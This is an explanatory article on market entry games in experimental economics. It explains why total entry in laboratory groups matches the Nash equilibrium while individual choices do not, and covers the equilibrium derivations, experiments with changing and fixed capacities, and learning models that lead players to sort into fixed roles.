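# Why total entry matches equilibrium in market entry games when individual choices do not

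## The market entry game and its equilibria

In a market entry game, each of N players decides whether to enter a market or stay out, at the same time and without consulting the others. The payoff from entering falls as more players enter. The market can stand for anything that crowding makes worse, and *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004) mentions going to a bar, driving on a road and surfing the web. Psychologists and economists have run the game with paid volunteers since the 1980s. The number of players who enter is usually close to what game theory predicts, but individual players do not behave as the theory requires.

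*Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players* (Sundali, Rapoport and Seale, 1995) reports that groups of 20 quickly settled on the predicted total, although their members followed quite different policies. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* (Rapoport, Seale, Erev and colleagues, 1998) reports that equilibrium theory fitted the totals extremely well, but that the differences between individuals did not shrink with practice. The economist Jack Ochs surveyed this literature in 1998 and concluded that individual behavior in all of the experiments contradicts the conditions for an equilibrium (quoted by Duffy and Hopkins). The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who ran an early version of the game, wrote that the result looked like magic. How strange the result is depends on what the theory predicts and how much.

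### The payoffs

Let c be the capacity of the market and m the number of players who enter in a given round, which is the total entry. In the standard version of the game the payoffs are:

- for staying out: v
- for entering: v + r(c − m)

Here v and r are positive constants, the same for everyone, and m includes the player whose payoff is being calculated. If exactly c players enter, entrants and non-entrants both receive v. Each further entrant lowers every entrant's payoff by r.

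*The Value of Cheap-Talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions* (Sundali and Seale, 2004) describes experiments in which v is 1 and r is 2. With a capacity of 10, seven entrants would earn 7 each and twelve would lose 3 each, while anyone who stayed out would earn 1 in either case. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes because each player gains less from entering as more of the others enter.

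### Equilibria in which every choice is certain

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a pure equilibrium, each player either enters for certain or stays out for certain.

Suppose that m players enter the market. Each earns v + r(c − m) and would earn v by staying out, so no entrant gains by leaving as long as m is at most c. A player who stays out earns v. Entering would raise the count to m + 1 and earn that player v + r(c − m − 1), which is more than v only if m is below c − 1. The pure equilibria are therefore the outcomes in which m is between c − 1 and c, inclusive. If c is a whole number, two totals qualify, c − 1 and c.

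With the payoffs above, if the capacity is 10 and ten players enter, each earns 1, and an eleventh entrant would lower the payoff to −1. If nine players enter, each earns 3, and a tenth would lower the payoff to 1, the same as that player earns by staying out. Sundali and Seale run the same check for a capacity of 11 and find equilibria with 10 or 11 entrants.

When nine players enter, a tenth would earn the same by entering as by staying out. The game therefore also has a continuum of equilibria in which nine players enter, ten stay out and the last one enters with any probability. Duffy and Hopkins eliminated these extra equilibria in their own six-player game by setting the capacity at 2.1. Only a total of 2 is then stable. The two entrants earn $8.20 each, the others earn $8.00, and anyone who switched would earn less.

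This derivation does not specify which players enter. With twenty identical players, there are 184,756 possible groups of ten entrants and 167,960 possible groups of nine, and each is an equilibrium. Having so many equilibria was a problem in theory before it became one in experiments. Selten and Güth dealt with how to select one of them in *Equilibrium point selection in a class of market entry games*, a 1979 working paper published in 1982.

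Robert Gary-Bobo's *On the existence of equilibrium points in a class of asymmetric market entry games* (1990) studies games between unequal firms, where an equilibrium may not exist. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) gives a small example with no pure equilibrium, in which an odd number of firms form a ring and each finds entry profitable exactly when the next firm stays out. In a pure equilibrium, entrants and non-entrants would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of firms. Laboratory players all face the same payoff rule, so their game always has a pure equilibrium, but they have no way to agree on which one to play. Sundali and Seale credit Amnon Rapoport with turning the model, in 1995, into a laboratory test of whether large groups can coordinate without talking.

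### Equilibria in which players randomize

A player may also enter with some probability p. This makes sense only if entering and staying out pay the same on average, since otherwise the player would earn more by always choosing the better option. An entrant counts toward the total, so entering pays v on average exactly when the expected number of *other* entrants is c − 1. Because the payoff falls linearly with the number of entrants, a player who cares only about average earnings can ignore how much that number varies around its expected value.

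In the symmetric mixed equilibrium every player enters with the same probability. Each faces N − 1 others, so (N − 1)p must equal c − 1, which gives

p = (c − 1)/(N − 1).

The constants v and r have dropped out. Doubling the stakes leaves the prediction where it was.

There are also asymmetric mixed equilibria, in which only some players randomize. Suppose j < c − 1 players enter for certain and k < N − c players stay out for certain. Each remaining player must again expect c − 1 others to enter. Since j of those entries are certain, the other N − j − k − 1 randomizers must add c − 1 − j entries on average, so each randomizer enters with probability (c − 1 − j)/(N − j − k − 1).

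The same condition fixes the expected total number of entrants, T. A player who randomizes, entering with probability p, expects T − p others to enter, and this must equal c − 1. So T = c − 1 + p, which lies between c − 1 and c because p is between 0 and 1. Since T is the same for every player, all the players who randomize in a given equilibrium must use the same p. The other players have no reason to switch, because those who enter for certain expect fewer than c − 1 others and those who stay out expect more.

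Duffy and Hopkins point out that in every equilibrium of the game, the average number of entrants is between c − 1 and c, regardless of who enters or how they decide. This is because if expected entry were above c, anyone who sometimes entered would earn more by staying out, and if it were below c − 1, anyone who sometimes stayed out would earn more by entering.

The minority game, a close relative of the market entry game, has the same structure. An odd number of players, 2k + 1, each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. *The minority game* (2007) gives equilibria in which k players are fixed on each side and the remaining player randomizes with any probability. It also gives a single symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone picks each side with probability one half and each side draws k + ½ players on average.

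### Twenty players and a capacity of ten

With N = 20 and c = 10, the same 9 or 10 players enter every round in a pure equilibrium, so the total never varies. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters with probability 9/19, or about 0.47, and the mean total is 20 × 9/19, or about 9.47. Since the players randomize independently, the variance of the total is Np(1 − p), or just under 5, and the standard deviation is about 2.2. The asymmetric mixed equilibria fall in between, as two examples in the table show.

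| Equilibrium (N = 20, c = 10) | Mean total entry | Standard deviation between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 always enter, 10 never do | 10 | 0 |
| 9 always enter, 11 never do | 9 | 0 |
| 8 always enter, 9 never do, 3 enter with probability 0.50 | 9.50 | 0.87 |
| 5 always enter, 5 never do, 10 enter with probability 0.44 | 9.44 | 1.57 |
| All 20 enter with probability 0.47 | 9.47 | 2.23 |

The mean totals differ by at most one player across the equilibria, but the spreads differ by more. Under the symmetric mixed equilibrium, the total would be 9 or 10 in only about one round in three, and it would be 6 or lower, or 13 or higher, in more than one round in six. With v = 1 and r = 2, an entrant earns 9 in a round with six entrants and loses 5 in a round with thirteen. Anyone in the market would therefore notice the difference between this equilibrium and a pure one, but an observer who recorded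 only the long-run average would hardly see it.

The range of possible means is always one player wide, which matters more in a small group. In the six-player game of Duffy and Hopkins, the pure equilibria have 2 entrants and the symmetric mixed equilibrium has 1.32 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the mean alone could help to tell them apart. In a group of 20, distinguishing a mean of 9.47 from 9 or 10 takes a great many rounds, and the gap is a smaller share of the players in larger groups.

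Equilibrium is also a poor outcome for the group. The players' combined earnings are Nv + r·m(c − m), which is highest when about half the capacity is in use. With a capacity of 10 and the payoffs above, five entrants would earn the group 70. Nine would earn it 38, and ten would earn it 20, the same as if there were no market. The symmetric mixed equilibrium also yields 20 on average. For a capacity of 8, Sundali and Seale report 52 with four entrants, against 34 or 20 in the pure equilibria. When total entry equals capacity, the players have competed away the whole gain from the market, so they have not cooperated in any useful sense.

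### Average, variation and individual choice

A prediction about this game can concern average total entry over many rounds, how much total entry varies between rounds, or each player's choices. When experimenters report that entry matched the Nash equilibrium, they usually mean the average. This is the least demanding of the three tests, because it cannot distinguish one equilibrium from another in a large group, or equilibrium from non-equilibrium behavior.

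Suppose that ten of the 20 players enter with probability 0.9 and the other ten with probability 0.05. Mean entry is 9.5, which is between c − 1 and c. But this is not an equilibrium, because players who randomize in an equilibrium must all use the same probability. The first ten expect only 8.6 others to enter, so they would do better to enter every time. The other ten expect 9.45 others to enter, so they would do better never to enter. All 20 therefore earn slightly less on average than they could, which can't be detected from mean entry alone.

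Variation in total entry is more informative than the mean, since the standard deviation ranges from 0 to 2.2 across the equilibria in the table. The 2.2 figure assumes that the players randomize independently. If all 20 instead acted on the toss of one shared coin, weighted to come up "enter" about 47 percent of the time, the mean would still be 9.47, but the total in each round would be either 0 or 20.

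The theory makes stricter predictions about individuals. In a pure equilibrium of the repeated game with fixed roles, each player does the same thing every round. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, all players enter equally often, and a player's last choice does not help predict the next one. Zwick and Rapoport (2002), in *Tacit Coordination in a Decentralized Market Entry Game with Fixed Capacity*, tested both predictions against each person's choices in a game with an entry fee and a different payoff rule. Some subjects always took the same action and some randomized with the equilibrium probability, but in the largest group, choices depended on earlier rounds in ways that rule out any kind of randomizing.

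*On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska, 2026) distinguishes "aggregate learning", in which expected entry approaches the interval from c − 1 to c, from "sorting", in which some players come to enter always and the rest never. A population can show aggregate learning long before it shows sorting.

Even two of the levels together can mislead. If ten of the 20 players enter in every odd-numbered round and the other ten in every even-numbered round, total entry is always 10, as in a pure equilibrium. Each player enters half the time, close to the 0.47 probability of entry in the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Only the order of each player's choices shows that the players are taking turns rather than keeping fixed roles or randomizing.

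## Experiments in which the capacity changed every round

Kahneman called his version the N* game. N* was the target, equivalent to the capacity, and N was the number of people who entered. He never published a formal report of the game, but he described it informally in "Experimental Economics: A Psychological Perspective", a short chapter in a 1988 volume that Reinhard Selten co-edited. He discussed it again in the autobiographical essay he wrote after winning the 2002 Nobel prize in economics.

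In *Autobiography* (2003), Kahneman recalls that after only a few trials the number of entrants was within one or two of the target, sometimes above it and sometimes below. Pogrebna and Schade (2009), in *Innovation, Entry into Multiple Markets and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, give the same range for the 1988 account. Kahneman talked to the participants and ran the obvious statistics, but found no consistent strategy that made sense.

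The remark about magic also comes from the essay, though Kahneman adds that the result would not have surprised an economist. He says it took him some time to see that the magic was an equilibrium: "the pattern we saw existed because no other pattern could be sustained." Erev and Rapoport (1998) had used the word well before the essay, in the title of *Coordination, "Magic," and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game*.

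If N were repeatedly three above N*, some entrants would stop entering, and if it were repeatedly three below, some people who had stayed out would start entering. But this argument is only about the total, which can stay near N* even when individual strategies are not in equilibrium. It also assumes that people see the results and react to them.

### How closely entry followed capacity

Rapoport (1995), in *Individual Strategies in a Market Entry Game*, turned the idea into a controlled experiment. PhD students with quantitative training played a 20-round game three times. Each of ten capacities came up once in the first half of each game and once in the second, in random order. At the start of each round the experimenter announced the capacity, and the players, separated by partitions and forbidden to talk, each decided privately whether to enter. In one session they learned after every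 round how many had entered and what they had earned, while in another they got no feedback until all 20 rounds were over.

Seale and Olson (2001) summarize the results in *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting* before describing their own experiments. Capacity and the number of entrants correlated strongly whether or not the players got feedback. In the final session the correlation averaged 0.91 and the gap between capacity and entry, c − m, averaged 1.20. The average gap in equilibrium is between 0 and 1, so by then too few students were entering, by a fraction of a player. According to Pogrebna and Schade, the students entered too often at first.

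Kahneman's explanation does not easily account for the session without feedback. Those players could not find out that a market had been too crowded, so they could not respond by leaving it, yet their entry still rose and fell with capacity. Some of the fit with equilibrium must come from how people first react to the announced capacity, before they can learn from experience.

The correlation between capacity and entry is a lenient measure of how well total entry fits the equilibrium. Suppose 20 players face the capacities 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, and all of them enter whenever the capacity is above 10. Nobody enters in half the rounds, and everybody enters in the other half. Coordination is very poor, since total entry misses capacity by five players on average, but the correlation is still 0.87. The average difference between capacity and entry, c − m, is exactly zero because the positive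 and negative misses cancel. If the same 20 players used the symmetric mixed equilibrium instead, the correlation would be about 0.96.

A figure of 0.91 is therefore consistent with good coordination but does not establish it. Kahneman's measure was cruder but more informative, because a total within one or two of the target in each trial rules out the all-or-nothing group. Rapoport's observations of individual students also rule it out, because the students followed markedly different rules.

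Sundali, Rapoport and Seale then ran two experiments with groups of 20, again with a publicly announced capacity and no entry fee. They reported that total entry coordinated quickly, and also how much more the players could have earned by entering less often and taking turns in the market. With payoffs of v = 1 and r = 2 and the ten capacities from 1 to 19 in the example above, the best possible plan would earn each player an average of 4.30 a round, compared with between 1.00 and 1.90 in the pure equilibria.

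Seale and Olson note that the players showed no sign of moving toward the better outcome. This is not surprising, since they would have had to invent a rotation scheme without talking. It does rule out cooperation within the groups as an explanation for the orderly totals. Seale and Olson looked for the same movement in their own groups and found none.

*Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* tested whether the result would hold for losses as well as gains. Staying out earned a sure gain in one version and brought a sure loss in the other. The equilibrium fitted the totals extremely well in both versions, consistent with the theory, in which the equilibria do not depend on v. Research by Kahneman and Amos Tversky had given good reason to expect too many entrants in the loss version. They had found that people often gamble to avoid a sure loss when they would not gamble to improve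 on a sure gain, and in this game entering is the gamble.

Seale and Olson then tried to disrupt the coordination by making the game more like a new industry. They put 180 students in nine groups of 20 and ran the game over a computer network, which allowed many more rounds than collecting decisions by hand. Three groups played the basic game, and in two others the players paid unequal entry fees.

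Two further groups did not know the exact capacity. One was told only that it would be one of three consecutive numbers, such as 6, 7 or 8, each equally likely, and the other was given a range of five numbers. Because the payoff falls linearly as more players enter, a player who cares only about average earnings should treat "6, 7 or 8" like a certain 7. A player who dislikes risk might stay out more often. Neither the fees nor the uncertainty harmed coordination much.

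The last two groups played a version with a threshold, and they did have trouble coordinating at or near it. Below the threshold, choices were strategic complements, meaning that each player gained more from entering as more of the others entered. This version drew on an idea from organizational research that the first firms in a new industry struggle because banks, suppliers and workers do not yet take it seriously. With the fees and the uncertain capacity, entry had still become less attractive as more players entered, but that was not true below the threshold.

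### Different players, different cutoffs

A player who faces a new capacity each round needs a rule for deciding whether to enter at each capacity. The simplest is a cutoff rule, under which the player enters if the capacity is at least some number k and otherwise stays out. With ten capacities, there are 1,024 possible combinations of entering and staying out, and only 11 of them are cutoff rules.

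Players who all have the same cutoff form the all-or-nothing group described above, but if the cutoffs differ in the right way, total entry matches equilibrium at every capacity. For example, with the ten odd capacities from 1 to 19, one player could have a cutoff of 1, two players a cutoff of 3, two a cutoff of 5, and so on up to two with a cutoff of 19, while the last player never enters. Each time the capacity rises by two, two more players enter. The table compares this group with the others.

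| Capacity | Entrants if all 20 enter above 10 | Entrants with staggered cutoffs | Entrants in the symmetric mixed equilibrium: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.1 (1.4) |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 6.3 (2.1) |
| 11 | 20 | 11 | 10.5 (2.2) |
| 15 | 20 | 15 | 14.7 (2.0) |
| 19 | 20 | 19 | 18.9 (1.0) |

When all players have the same payoffs and nobody randomizes, total entry can match the equilibrium only if players behave differently from one another. Differences between players therefore need not be a flaw in coordination, and Seale and Olson call them a necessary condition for equilibrium. The staggered cutoffs are a pure equilibrium at every capacity, because exactly c players enter in each round.

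Average entry is similar in the staggered group and the symmetric mixed equilibrium, but the number of times each player enters would be very different. Over 100 rounds, with each capacity coming up ten times, each player in the symmetric mixed equilibrium would enter about 47 times, give or take 4. In the staggered group, one player would enter 100 times and another never, with the rest spread between them.

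Only some of the laboratory players were nearer to the staggered group. The PhD students Rapoport studied followed deterministic rules more strictly as they gained experience, and the rules varied widely from student to student. Rapoport found that these rules combined to produce distributions of entry that supported the Nash equilibrium. That evidence alone might suggest that the players were converging on a pure equilibrium.

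The later experiments make this conclusion hard to defend, because many players did not have a stable cutoff or any recognizable rule. Taken alone, the lasting differences between players in the 100-round sessions of *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* would fit the staggered cutoffs.

The clearest evidence comes from Seale and Rapoport (2000), in *Elicitation of Strategy Profiles in Large Group Coordination Games*. In the earlier experiments, a player made one choice per round, at one capacity, so an observer had to infer the player's rule from decisions made many rounds apart. A player who entered at a capacity of 9 early on and stayed out at 11 later might have been following an odd rule, might have changed their mind, or might have been choosing at random. Seale and Rapoport used the strategy method, which asks each player for a complete plan, with a choice for every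 capacity that might come up. An observer can then see directly whether a plan is a cutoff rule, and can compare it with the same player's plan in the next period.

Of 60 players, only three seemed to be trying to randomize between periods. About half moved slowly toward cutoff rules. More than a quarter produced patterns that Seale and Rapoport could not classify. For instance, no cutoff rule would have a player enter at capacities of 5 and 13 but not at 9. Total entry was no different from that in experiments where players decided one round at a time, so asking for whole plans does not seem to have changed how the groups behaved. The equilibrium again matched total entry very well across many capacities.

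### Two markets, and players with unequal costs

In the basic game, the theory predicts how many players should enter but not which ones, so an observer has few ways to show that an individual player is departing from it. Rapoport, Darryl Seale and Eyal Winter ran two variants in which the theory makes more specific predictions.

In *An experimental study of coordination and learning in iterated two-market entry games* (Rapoport, Seale and Winter, 2000), players chose each round whether to enter one of two markets or stay out. Entry was free, and the markets' capacities changed at random from round to round. In a pure equilibrium, each market fills to within one player of its capacity, so total entry is close to the sum of the two capacities. With capacities of 4 and 8, about twelve players should enter, roughly four in one market and eight in the other.

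Both numbers were close to the prediction, and the players seem to have reached each one in a different way. Most came to use a cutoff on the combined capacity to decide whether to enter. Their choice of market looked random, with odds that depended on how the two capacities compared.

If twelve players enter and each picks the larger market with probability two thirds, the average split is correct, with eight in the larger market and four in the smaller, but that exact split occurs in only about one round in four. Equilibrium theory allows some players to randomize while others do not, but it does not explain why the same person should be deterministic about entering and random about which market to choose.

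Rapoport, Seale and Winter (2002), in *Coordination and learning behavior in large groups with asymmetric players*, charged some players more than others to enter. When fees differ, the theory predicts something about who enters. Seale and Olson, for example, charged four players in each group of 20 a fee of 1 to enter, four a fee of 2, and so on up to four who paid 5. Everyone knew how the fees were distributed. An entrant earned 1 + 2(c − m) minus the fee, and a player who stayed out earned 1.

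Suppose the capacity is 10. If eight players enter, each earns 5 before the fee, so players with a fee of 4 or less do at least as well as they would by staying out. If a ninth entered, each entrant would earn only 3 before the fee, so only players with a fee of 1 could gain by entering. Every pure equilibrium therefore has exactly eight entrants, including all four players with the lowest fee and none of the four with the highest. Players with fees in between fill the other four places, in any of several combinations.

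In two separate studies, Rapoport and colleagues found remarkable coordination in total entry, and the equilibrium accounted for it. The equilibrium was less successful in explaining the differences between players with different costs, or among players with the same cost. This is stronger evidence against the theory than the disorder in the basic game, because a defender could say the theory was never meant to predict which players would enter that game. In these studies, the theory made predictions about groups of players as well as about the total, and only those about the total held up well.

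Rapoport and colleagues did better with a model in which each player starts with a personal cutoff and adjusts it after every round, depending on what the player did and how it turned out. Players in this model never work out an equilibrium. The adjustments shrink as the game goes on, so some of the differences that players bring into the laboratory can last to the end, which would explain why practice did not remove them.

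### Why the choices do not form an equilibrium

The symmetric mixed equilibrium is the easier of the two to reject. In it, all players randomize with the same probability of entering. But players differed greatly in how often they entered, those with cutoff rules were not randomizing, and only three of the 60 appeared to randomize.

Rejecting the pure equilibria takes more care. Seale and Olson treat Rapoport's deterministic players as evidence against equilibrium at the individual level, but they mean the mixed equilibrium. A group of deterministic players can be in a pure equilibrium, as the staggered cutoffs show, but only if the same c or c − 1 players enter every time a given capacity comes up. A group fails this condition if its members are still shifting their cutoffs, or if its total entry varies by a player or two at the same capacity.

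In an asymmetric mixed equilibrium, some players use pure strategies and the rest all enter with the same probability, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Duffy and Hopkins describe the data in similar terms, with some subjects apparently mixing and others playing pure strategies. But their description is much looser than the theory, so it does not show that subjects played such an equilibrium.

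In a survey for a volume of essays in Rapoport's honor, Ochs wrote that the distributions of total entry "are not produced by Nash equilibrium profiles", as quoted by Duffy and Hopkins (a profile is the full list of the players' strategies). This claim is stronger than saying that people are noisy, because an equilibrium could still explain the totals if players followed it with occasional mistakes. Ochs concluded that the totals had some other source, and that their agreement with the equilibrium prediction was no evidence that the players were following an equilibrium. Many kinds of behavior would give nearly the same averages, including entering with probability c/N.

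Practice did so little to correct the players partly because their mistakes barely reduced their payoffs. Suppose that total entry averages half a player below some capacity, and that one player enters 80 percent of the time at that capacity. With r = 2, entering earns this player an average of 0.6 more than staying out. The best reply is to enter every time, so entering only 80 percent of the time loses an average of 0.12 a round. If the total varies by two players from round to round, the payoff from entering varies by four. Nobody could detect a loss of 0.12 amid that variation in the few rounds with the same capacity.

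### What a changing capacity hides

Changing the capacity every round makes it harder for total entry to match capacity by luck. If the capacity were always 10, 20 people who ignored the payoffs and tossed coins to decide whether to enter would match it on average, but they could not also match capacities of 3 and 17. A group whose entry rises and falls with the announced capacity must be responding to it.

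The same feature makes fixed roles very difficult to learn. In Rapoport's 20-round game, each capacity came up only twice. Even in a 100-round session with ten equally frequent capacities, each comes up only ten times, with an average of nine other rounds in between. What a player learns at one capacity also doesn't fully apply at another. A player who has learned to stay out when the capacity is 7 may be needed in the market when it is 11, and the right choice at 9 depends on the capacities at which the other players enter. Duffy and Hopkins point out that the equilibrium strategies change whenever the capacity does, which makes it extremely hard for a group to settle on an equilibrium.

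Telling players how many entered helps them only a little, because it doesn't tell them who entered. Someone who learns that eleven players entered a market with a capacity of ten knows that one of them should stay out next time, but not which one. If several of the eleven stay out when that capacity comes up again, too few players will enter.

These experiments may have found no settled roles because people never sort themselves into permanent entrants and permanent outsiders. It is also possible that people do so given enough time with the same problem, and that the experiments ended too early or changed the problem too often. About half of Seale and Rapoport's players drifted slowly toward cutoffs, which gives some support to the second explanation. The players whose plans could not be classified fit either explanation, since they may have had no rule or may still have been looking for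 one. To separate the two explanations, Duffy and Hopkins kept the capacity fixed for 100 rounds.

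## Experiments with a fixed capacity, and models of learning

With a fixed capacity, each player faces the same decision every round, so if a group still fails to reach an equilibrium, a changing capacity cannot be the reason.

*Coordination, “Magic,” and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* describes a 12-player game that stayed the same for 20 rounds. Erev and Rapoport varied how much the players knew. Some did not know the payoff rule and learned only their own payoff after each round. Even with so little information, total entry was close to equilibrium after about five rounds, and it got there sooner when players knew more.

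Players who don't know the payoff rule can't calculate an equilibrium, so reasoning about the game cannot explain this result. Trial and error might explain it, since the quick convergence was consistent with a simple trial-and-error model that Alvin Roth and Ido Erev had published in 1995.

Duffy and Hopkins note that individual players in this experiment moved closer to the symmetric mixed equilibrium over the 20 rounds, but also alternated less, repeating their previous choice more often. Someone who always entered with the same probability would switch at a steady rate, so the decline suggests that players were moving toward fixed choices. The group seemed to be moving toward two different equilibria at once, and 20 rounds were too few to show where it would end up.

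The quick convergence of total entry also depends on the payoff rule. In the game that Zwick and Rapoport studied, only a known number of firms could profit from a new market, and payoffs were not the usual linear function of the number of entrants. They varied the capacity, the entry fee and whether groups kept the same members. All three affected behavior, and total entry showed no sign of converging to equilibrium.

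Some of Zwick and Rapoport's subjects randomized, each at their own rate. The largest group reacted to earlier rounds, following what Zwick and Rapoport call a simple principle of strategic reasoning. Players in the linear games were just as varied, but their totals were orderly, so a mixture of types is not enough to make total entry match equilibrium. The totals may have differed because, when payoffs are not linear, players can no longer ignore how much the number of entrants varies around its average, and that variation is harder to learn.

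### Two models of learning

Duffy and Hopkins analyzed two models that differ in how much information a player uses. In the simpler one, which they call simple reinforcement, each player has two positive numbers, or propensities: q₁ for entering and q₂ for staying out. Each round has three steps:

1. The player enters with probability q₁/(q₁ + q₂).
2. The player receives the payoff for that action.
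3. The player adds that payoff to the propensity for the action just taken and leaves the other propensity alone.

In Duffy and Hopkins's own experiment, v is 8, r is 2 and c is 2.1. A player who starts with a propensity of 20 to enter and 20 to stay out enters with probability 0.50. If the player enters alone, the payoff is 10.20, which raises the propensity to enter to 30.20 and the probability to 0.60. If three others also enter, the payoff is only 4.20, and the probability rises to 0.55.

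Even a bad payoff from entering makes entry more likely, but staying out would have added 8 to the other propensity and lowered the probability of entering to 0.42. Averaged over the two choices the player might have made, the probability of entering next time therefore falls in a market this crowded. Players in this model do not have to compare the two actions or know that other players exist. The payoffs do have to be positive, because a negative propensity would make no sense as part of a probability.

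Learning also slows down. In the first round, a payoff of 8 changes the probability of entry by eight percentage points. After 100 rounds with payoffs of about 8 each, the two propensities add up to about 840, and another payoff of 8 changes the probability by less than one percentage point.

The other model, stochastic fictitious play, also gives credit for the action not taken. A player who stays out while two others enter works out that a third entrant would have earned 6.20 and adds 6.20 to the propensity to enter. The propensity to stay out grows by v every round, whatever the player does. After n rounds, q₁/n is therefore the average payoff that entering has brought or would have brought, and q₂/n is the average for staying out. The player enters with probability

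exp(βq₁/n) / [exp(βq₁/n) + exp(βq₂/n)].

The constant β measures how strongly the player responds to a difference in averages. If β is zero, the player enters with probability one half, whatever the averages. With β at 5, which Duffy and Hopkins treat as a typical value, the player enters with probability 0.73 when entering averages 8.20 and staying out averages 8.00. If entering averages only 6.20, the player enters about once in 8,000 rounds. To play this way, people must know the payoff rule and see how many others entered, whereas simple reinforcement requires them to know only their own earnings.

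### Why both models lead to sorting

Under simple reinforcement, the expected change in a player's probability of entering, y, is approximately

(1/Q) × y(1 − y) × r(c − 1 − expected number of other entrants),

where Q is the sum of that player's propensities. The last factor is what the player can expect to gain by entering rather than staying out. If it is positive, the player drifts toward entering, and if it is negative, toward staying out. The middle factor is close to zero for anyone who nearly always enters or nearly always stays out, so such players hardly move. Without the 1/Q, this is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, which describes how a type that does better than average spreads through a population. For stochastic fictitious play, the expected change has almost the same form, with a small extra term for the noise in players' choices.

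In a game with two players and a capacity of 1.5, each player enters with probability 0.5 in the mixed equilibrium. If both enter with probability 0.6, each faces an opponent who enters too often, so both cut back and play returns toward the equilibrium. If instead one player enters with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, expected total entry is still 1, as in equilibrium. But the first player faces an opponent who enters less than half the time and gains by entering more, while the second faces one who enters more than half the time and gains by entering less. Each player's adjustment strengthens the other's incentive to adjust, until one always enters and the other never does.

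Mathematicians call an equilibrium a saddle point when play approaches it from some directions and moves away from it in others. Duffy and Hopkins proved that every mixed equilibrium of the market entry game is a saddle point, for any number of players and whether or not some of them play pure strategies.

The reason is the same as with two players. If everyone enters slightly too often, everyone loses by it and the total falls. If the total is right but one player enters more often than the rest, that player faces slightly fewer *other* entrants than they do, because nobody competes with themselves, and so gains from entering even more often. Near the symmetric mixed equilibrium with N players, Duffy and Hopkins's equations imply that an error in the total shrinks N − 1 times as fast as differences between players grow, or 5 times as fast in a group of six and 19 times as fast in a group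 of 20.

This accounts for the two trends in Erev and Rapoport's experiment. A group of fairly similar players first corrects its total entry, which brings it closer to the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Meanwhile, small differences between the players grow and eventually move the group away from that equilibrium. Early movement toward the mixed equilibrium is therefore no evidence that the group will stay there.

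The proof needed two further steps. Play could avoid every saddle point and still cycle forever, so Duffy and Hopkins first found a quantity that the expected motion always increases until play comes to rest, which means that the motion cannot return to an earlier point. In their six-player game, this quantity is 1.45 at the symmetric mixed equilibrium, 1.61 at the equilibrium where two players stay out and four randomize, and 2.40 at every pure equilibrium. The second step concerns the narrow paths that lead into a saddle point. Because players' choices are partly random, the chance of staying on such a path forever is zero.

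Simple reinforcement therefore leads to a pure equilibrium with probability one. Stochastic fictitious play does too if β is large enough, except that players never become completely predictable. With β at 5, the six-player group would end with an average of 1.78 entrants and a standard deviation of 0.51, rather than exactly 2 entrants every round. Both results require a capacity that is not a whole number, because with a whole-number capacity one player can be indifferent between entering and staying out.

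These results concern the infinitely long run. They predict that the same players will eventually enter every time, but not that this will happen within an hour in a laboratory.

### One hundred rounds of the same game

To find out, Duffy and Hopkins divided 54 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh into nine groups of six. Each group played the same game 100 times. A lone entrant earned $10.20, two earned $8.20 each, and each further entrant lowered the payoff by another $2, down to $0.20 each if all six entered. Staying out always paid $8.00. The players could not communicate. Duffy and Hopkins paid them for one randomly chosen round in each block of 25, plus $5 for turning up.

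Three groups had limited information. They chose between actions labeled X and Y, saw only their own payoffs and did not know that they were playing with anyone else. Three groups had aggregate information. They knew the payoff rule and learned after each round how many players had entered and what each action had paid. The last three groups had full information. They also saw every player's choice, listed by ID number, with the last ten rounds always on the screen.

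Simple reinforcement predicts sorting at the same speed in all three treatments, since players use only their own payoffs. Fictitious play makes no clear prediction for players with limited information, but it predicts no difference between aggregate and full information, because only the number of other entrants matters, not their identities.

In a pure equilibrium, two players would always enter and four would never enter. In any equilibrium, average entry would be between 1.1 and 2.1. The table shows how the nine groups compared.

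| Information | Mean entry, all 100 rounds | Mean entry, last 10 rounds | Standard deviation, last 10 | Players who always entered, last 10 | Players who never entered, last 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, group 1 | 1.65 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0 | 2 |
| Limited, group 2 | 1.92 | 1.90 | 0.54 | 1 | 3 |
| Limited, group 3 | 2.10 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 1 | 3 |
| Aggregate, group 1 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 0.83 | 0 | 2 |
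| Aggregate, group 2 | 2.17 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregate, group 3 | 2.39 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 1 | 2 |
| Full, group 1 | 2.21 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2 | 4 |
| Full, group 2 | 2.18 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2 | 4 |
| Full, group 3 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 0.63 | 1 | 3 |

Two of the groups with full information ended in a pure equilibrium. Group 1 held one from round 41 to round 51, lost it, and then held a different one for the last 46 rounds. Group 2 held one for only the last 15 rounds.

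Group 3 managed only seven rounds, from 63 to 69. Exactly two players entered in every round from 61 to 70, but in rounds 63 and 70 one of the usual entrants stayed out and someone else entered. The total alone would show ten perfect rounds. By the end of the session, four players had fixed roles, and the other two were sharing the second place, entering 70 and 30 percent of the time.

The groups with limited information came almost as close to a pure equilibrium. In their last ten rounds, three or four of the six players stayed out at least 90 percent of the time, and one or two entered more than half the time. These players did not know that there was a market or that it had room for two, so their results are the experiment's best evidence for simple reinforcement learning.

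More information did not always produce more sorting. Duffy and Hopkins measured how unequally players shared the entries with a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it is 0 if everyone enters equally often and 0.67 if two players make all the entries. In the last ten rounds, the coefficient averaged 0.62 with limited information, 0.50 with aggregate information and 0.65 with full information.

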